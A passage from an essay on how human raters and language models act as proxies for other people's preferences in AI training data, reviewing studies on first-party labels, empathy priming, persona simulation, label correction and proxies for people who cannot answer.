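The models exaggerated the difference for Black annotators, showed a difference for women where there was almost none, and shifted their ratings in the wrong direction for Asian annotators. This standard assumes that a model's initial ratings are close to the average person's, which may not be true. Comparing two named groups avoids that problem. Black annotators rated the comments 0.070 higher than White annotators did, whereas the models' ratings for the two groups differed by 0.106.

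A rater who fails a swap check by giving the same answer for teenagers and teachers may be substituting her own taste, or she may believe that everybody likes warmth. To tell which, the tester has to know what the rater would choose for herself.

### Where the comparison with facilitated communication breaks down

A facilitator claims to transmit a message that the disabled person has composed. If that person knows the colour of the family car and can spell it, they should be able to answer even when the facilitator doesn't know the colour, so asking about one fact hidden from the facilitator can show who is writing. A rater claims only to infer what the girl would want, and even an honest and careful rater who knows nothing about her will often be wrong.

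An uninformed rater may also have good reason to rely on her own taste, as Krueger and Clement argue about projection in general. If she knew only that the user was a person, a 28–12 split might reflect sensible guessing.

The tester must therefore hide the girl's choices on the test pairs but give the rater enough other information to predict them. A short acquaintance may not be enough. In one of Eyal and colleagues' experiments, people predicted a stranger's opinions after a brief introduction. With no special instructions, their predictions correlated at only 0.07 with the stranger's real answers and at 0.19 with their own answers. When people predicted a romantic partner's opinions, the correlations were 0.33 and 0.36.

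A simple rule can show whether the rater had enough information. Suppose she sees ten of the girl's earlier choices, and in nine of them the girl picked the reply that asked her a question. If "choose the reply with a question" correctly predicts 30 of the 40 disagreements, the rater had enough information to get more than 12 right. If no rule, friend or other rater can beat a coin toss with the same information, we can learn little about the rater from her failure.

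The evidence from wrong answers also differs. When a pair typed "bus", they could have typed any of thousands of words, and the tester had arranged for only the facilitator to see a bus. A single answer like this can be strong evidence of who wrote the word. A rater chooses between only two replies, and nobody assigned her taste, which may be correlated with her age, her beliefs about teenagers and the way she reads a message. A tester therefore needs many choices, and preferably a change in her taste, to show that she substituted it.

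### Asking the people concerned

Asking people what they want is more reliable than imagining it. In Eyal and colleagues' final experiment, one member of each of 104 couples predicted how the other would rate 20 opinion statements on a seven-point scale. Beforehand, some predictors spent five minutes asking their partner about the statements, while others spent the same time writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were the partner.

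| Preparation | Exactly right, out of 20 | Number they thought were right |
|---|---|---|
| Any strategy they liked | 4.90 | 12.60 |
| Imagining the partner's day | 3.95 | 13.48 |
| Asking about half the statements | 6.35 or 7.43, depending on which half | 13.53 or 14.45 |
| Asking about all the statements | 8.60 | 14.80 |

Even those who asked about everything were exactly right less than half the time, partly because they had to turn a spoken answer into a number, but their predictions were within about one point of the real answer on average. Confidence did little to identify the best predictors, since people who had only imagined their partner's day thought they had done almost as well as people who had asked.

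Developers can collect first-party labels, so that no rater has to predict someone else's preferences. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons in which 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India chose the replies they themselves preferred. The participants wrote many of the prompts and explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

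People's own choices can still mislead a developer if none of the available replies is what they want. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a grieving user who would like a chatbot to affirm their faith. If all four replies offer secular comfort, the user can only choose the least disappointing one.

To see how common this is, the researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the five countries, offering them replies written to express different values. They also collected replies from 21 language models. The models' English replies matched only 41% of people's preferences and leaned towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, four replies from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that emphasised economic and physical security. The figures are approximate because the language model used to classify the replies had been right on 80–91% of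 those with known values.

When Zhang and colleagues asked a model to write four replies together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets that included a traditional reply rose from 15% to 60%. They used this method for Community Alignment. With this method, the developer in the running example would be less likely to offer the girl two cool replies and then record that she likes cool replies.

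The dataset could also supply much of the material for the blind test. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the typical participant made 67 comparisons. A researcher could show new raters some of one participant's choices and explanations, then ask them to predict the rest and to say what they would choose themselves. But the Brazilian participants would themselves become proxies if a developer treated their choices as those of all Brazilians.

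### Empathy exercises

When the people concerned are hard to reach, a developer might try to make raters better at imagining them. Across 24 experiments, Eyal and colleagues found that telling people to put themselves in another person's shoes did not make their predictions more accurate, and may have made them slightly less so. In a survey, about two thirds of 336 people had expected it to help. Overall, the instruction made people rely less on their own perspective, but what they relied on instead was no more accurate.

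Kwon, Clark and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling In Their Shoes*, report a better result for "cognitive empathy priming", an exercise meant to help annotators consider other perspectives. When labeling sexist material, annotators who had done the exercise agreed with an expert consensus 8–20 percentage points more often than those who had not. Language models trained on the primed annotators' labels agreed with the experts about 16% better than models trained on ordinary labels.

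The experts may be proxies too. If a developer wants to know what women find sexist, agreement with experts is useful only if the experts represent women accurately. Kwon and colleagues say their findings hold after allowing for possible expert bias, but their one-page abstract does not describe the experts.

The exercise could also have increased agreement with the experts without improving annotators' understanding of women. If the experts label more remarks as sexist than ordinary annotators do, anything that makes annotators more suspicious will increase agreement. Kwon and colleagues report in their official summary that annotators also agreed with one another much more, as they would if they had all become stricter. A fairer test would compare annotators' labels with women's own judgments and include remarks that most women consider harmless but annotators might flag. Until someone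 runs that test, the exercise is a promising way to teach annotators an expert standard, but there is little evidence that it reduces substitution.

### Simulated groups

A developer can also tell a language model to answer as a woman, a Christian or a 14-year-old. This takes little effort, but the model's answers may reflect its own defaults or a stereotype.

In *From Self to Other*, Piot and Parapar (2026) told three small open models either to judge a comment for hate speech as a member of one group or to predict how another group would judge it. When Llama 3.1 judged comments as a man, its agreement with women's majority verdicts was only 0.17, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When it played the same man but predicted what women would think, agreement rose to 0.44. Piot and Parapar suggest that a model told to be someone may project its default judgment, whereas a model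 told to predict someone has to account for a different view, but they did not test this explanation.

Although Llama improved, it may have understated real differences between men and women. Its predictions for the two sexes agreed at 0.86, while real men's and women's majority verdicts agreed at 0.65. A model can also reproduce how much two groups disagree without reproducing either group's views. In another model, Nemo, simulated men and women agreed at 0.68, close to the real figure. But its simulated men agreed with real women no better than chance, and its simulated women did no better with real men. Asking Nemo to predict barely changed either result.

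Other models fail the swap check because they barely distinguish between groups. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) reports that models often simulated very similar answers for groups with substantially different opinions.

Occhipinti and colleagues tested 23 open models on rating offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. Even without a demographic instruction, the models' ratings were closest to those of White and college-educated annotators. For models trained to follow instructions, adding a group's description to the prompt made little difference on average, but it moved their ratings slightly closer to those of White annotators and men, and further from those of Black annotators, Asian annotators and women. The largest drop in agreement was with Black women on offensiveness.

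The researchers compared the whole spread of each group's answers because an average can hide disagreement. In one of their examples, four men and four women gave a comment the same average rating, but the men's ratings were middling while the women's ranged from "not offensive at all" to "very offensive".

A model's ratings may move closer to a group's for reasons unrelated to the group's perspective. The models initially rated emails as much less polite than people did. Describing almost any group to them raised their ratings, bringing them closer to people's, but only 5 of 11 descriptions moved the ratings in the direction that group actually differed. A developer who saw only the better scores might think the models had learned to represent the groups.

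Training a model on real annotators' labels helps mostly by teaching it about those individuals. For *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model on datasets containing 147,648 labels from 2,614 people. Giving it each annotator's age, gender, race and education improved its predictions, but giving it an identification number improved them much more. Demographics helped mainly when an annotator had a unique combination of traits, which worked like an identification number. For people absent from the training data, neither kind of information improved predictions beyond using the text alone. A few of the girl's earlier choices may therefore help both human raters and models more than a detailed description of girls like her.

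Most of these models are small or old by late 2026 standards, and newer ones may do better. But size alone seems unlikely to solve the problem, since Occhipinti and colleagues found that larger models, up to 70 billion parameters, benefited no more from demographic instructions than smaller ones.

Developers also need to be careful when testing whether a model can replace a person. *AltRA-Test* (2026) describes a simulation in which annotators belong to a larger and a smaller group with different views. A model passes if agreement among the annotators does not fall too much when its labels replace a person's. A model that followed the smaller group rarely passed, while one that ignored that group passed. A developer who wanted to represent the smaller group would therefore choose the wrong model by relying on this test.

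### Correcting model labels with human ones

A developer can use cheap model labels without fully trusting them. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, 2026) presents a method called Perspective-Driven Inference, which corrects a model's ratings in a way that resembles Duan and colleagues' calibration of outsiders' estimates.

1. A language model rates every text.
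2. The researchers collect some human ratings at random and measure how far the model was off.
3. A second, simpler model learns from the annotators' characteristics which groups the language model represents badly.
4. The researchers spend more of the remaining budget on people from those groups, updating the error predictions as they go.
5. They use the human ratings to correct the model's average for each group. Ratings that had a higher chance of selection count for less, so that the extra sampling doesn't distort the result.

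For example, if the model's average rating for people over 50 is 2.6, but people over 50 rate a sample of the same comments 0.8 lower on average than the model does, the corrected average is about 1.8.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested Perspective-Driven Inference with 200 human ratings per trial. When GPT-5.2 estimated how offensive people over 50 found Reddit comments, its error was between 24.5 and 28.4 percentage points, depending on the prompt. The method reduced this to 5.2 points. Choosing the human ratings at random gave an error of 5.6 points, so most of the improvement came from collecting human ratings.

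The extra attention to badly represented groups also came with a higher average error across all age groups, 6.0 points with the new method against 3.9 with random sampling. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore recommend the method for improving estimates for the hardest groups, and don't claim that it is better overall. It also requires more work from people whom models represent badly. When the material is hateful, this adds to the existing burden on safety raters from targeted groups.

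The method estimates a group's average rating, which isn't enough to train a reward model. A developer who learns that older people find comments less offensive than a model predicts still doesn't know which of two replies an older user would prefer. The method also needs some answers from the group itself.

### People who cannot answer for themselves

Some people can't answer the question themselves. Suppose a care home wants a voice assistant for a man with advanced dementia who no longer answers questions. Nobody can run the full blind test, because they have none of his choices to compare with the predictions. But staff can still look for evidence that doesn't depend on a proxy's imagination.

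A person who can't compare two paragraphs may still be able to give a partial answer by turning towards one of two voices, pushing a speaker away or handing over a picture card. Staff should offer the same choice several times and swap the positions of the options, in case the person always reaches to the right. They should also treat refusal as a possible answer instead of dismissing it as a symptom.

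Staff can also observe what he does when nobody asks him anything. They might play the voices on different days and film him to record how long he listens and whether he becomes agitated. Someone who doesn't know which voice was playing should score the video with the sound off, because a daughter who loves the warm voice may see a smile where others see a grimace. Behaviour still needs interpretation, as Boynton's two explanations of Betsy's hitting showed. He might listen for longer because he enjoys the voice or because it confuses him.

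Several proxies are better than one if they answer separately and know him from different settings. A daughter, a night nurse and an old friend might each predict which voice he would prefer before hearing the others' answers. Agreement among proxies is weaker evidence if they share a source of error, such as the working conditions Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk discuss. For example, three nurses from the same exhausting shift might all want the quieter voice themselves.

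Knowing the proxies' own preferences helps. If the daughter likes the warm voice, the nurse dislikes it, and both predict that the man would choose it, projection can't easily explain their agreement. With enough proxies predicting for the same man, a researcher could estimate λ, as with Republicans who all predict for the same Democrats, but still couldn't estimate β without knowing what the man wants.

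The developer should then record who supplied each label and on what basis.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Represented person | Resident, 81, with advanced dementia |
| Source | His daughter, who visits weekly |
| Question | Which voice would he prefer? |
| Prediction | The warm voice |
| Her own preference | The warm voice |
| Other evidence | He turned towards the warm voice in 7 of 10 trials |
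| First-party answer | None |

This record keeps the developer from counting the daughter's prediction as the man's own choice, though it doesn't make the prediction more accurate. His seven turns out of ten towards the warm voice are also weak support for it, since someone with no preference would turn that way at least as often in about one in six sets of ten trials. If a therapist later finds a reliable way for him to choose, the developer can find and replace the labels his daughter supplied.
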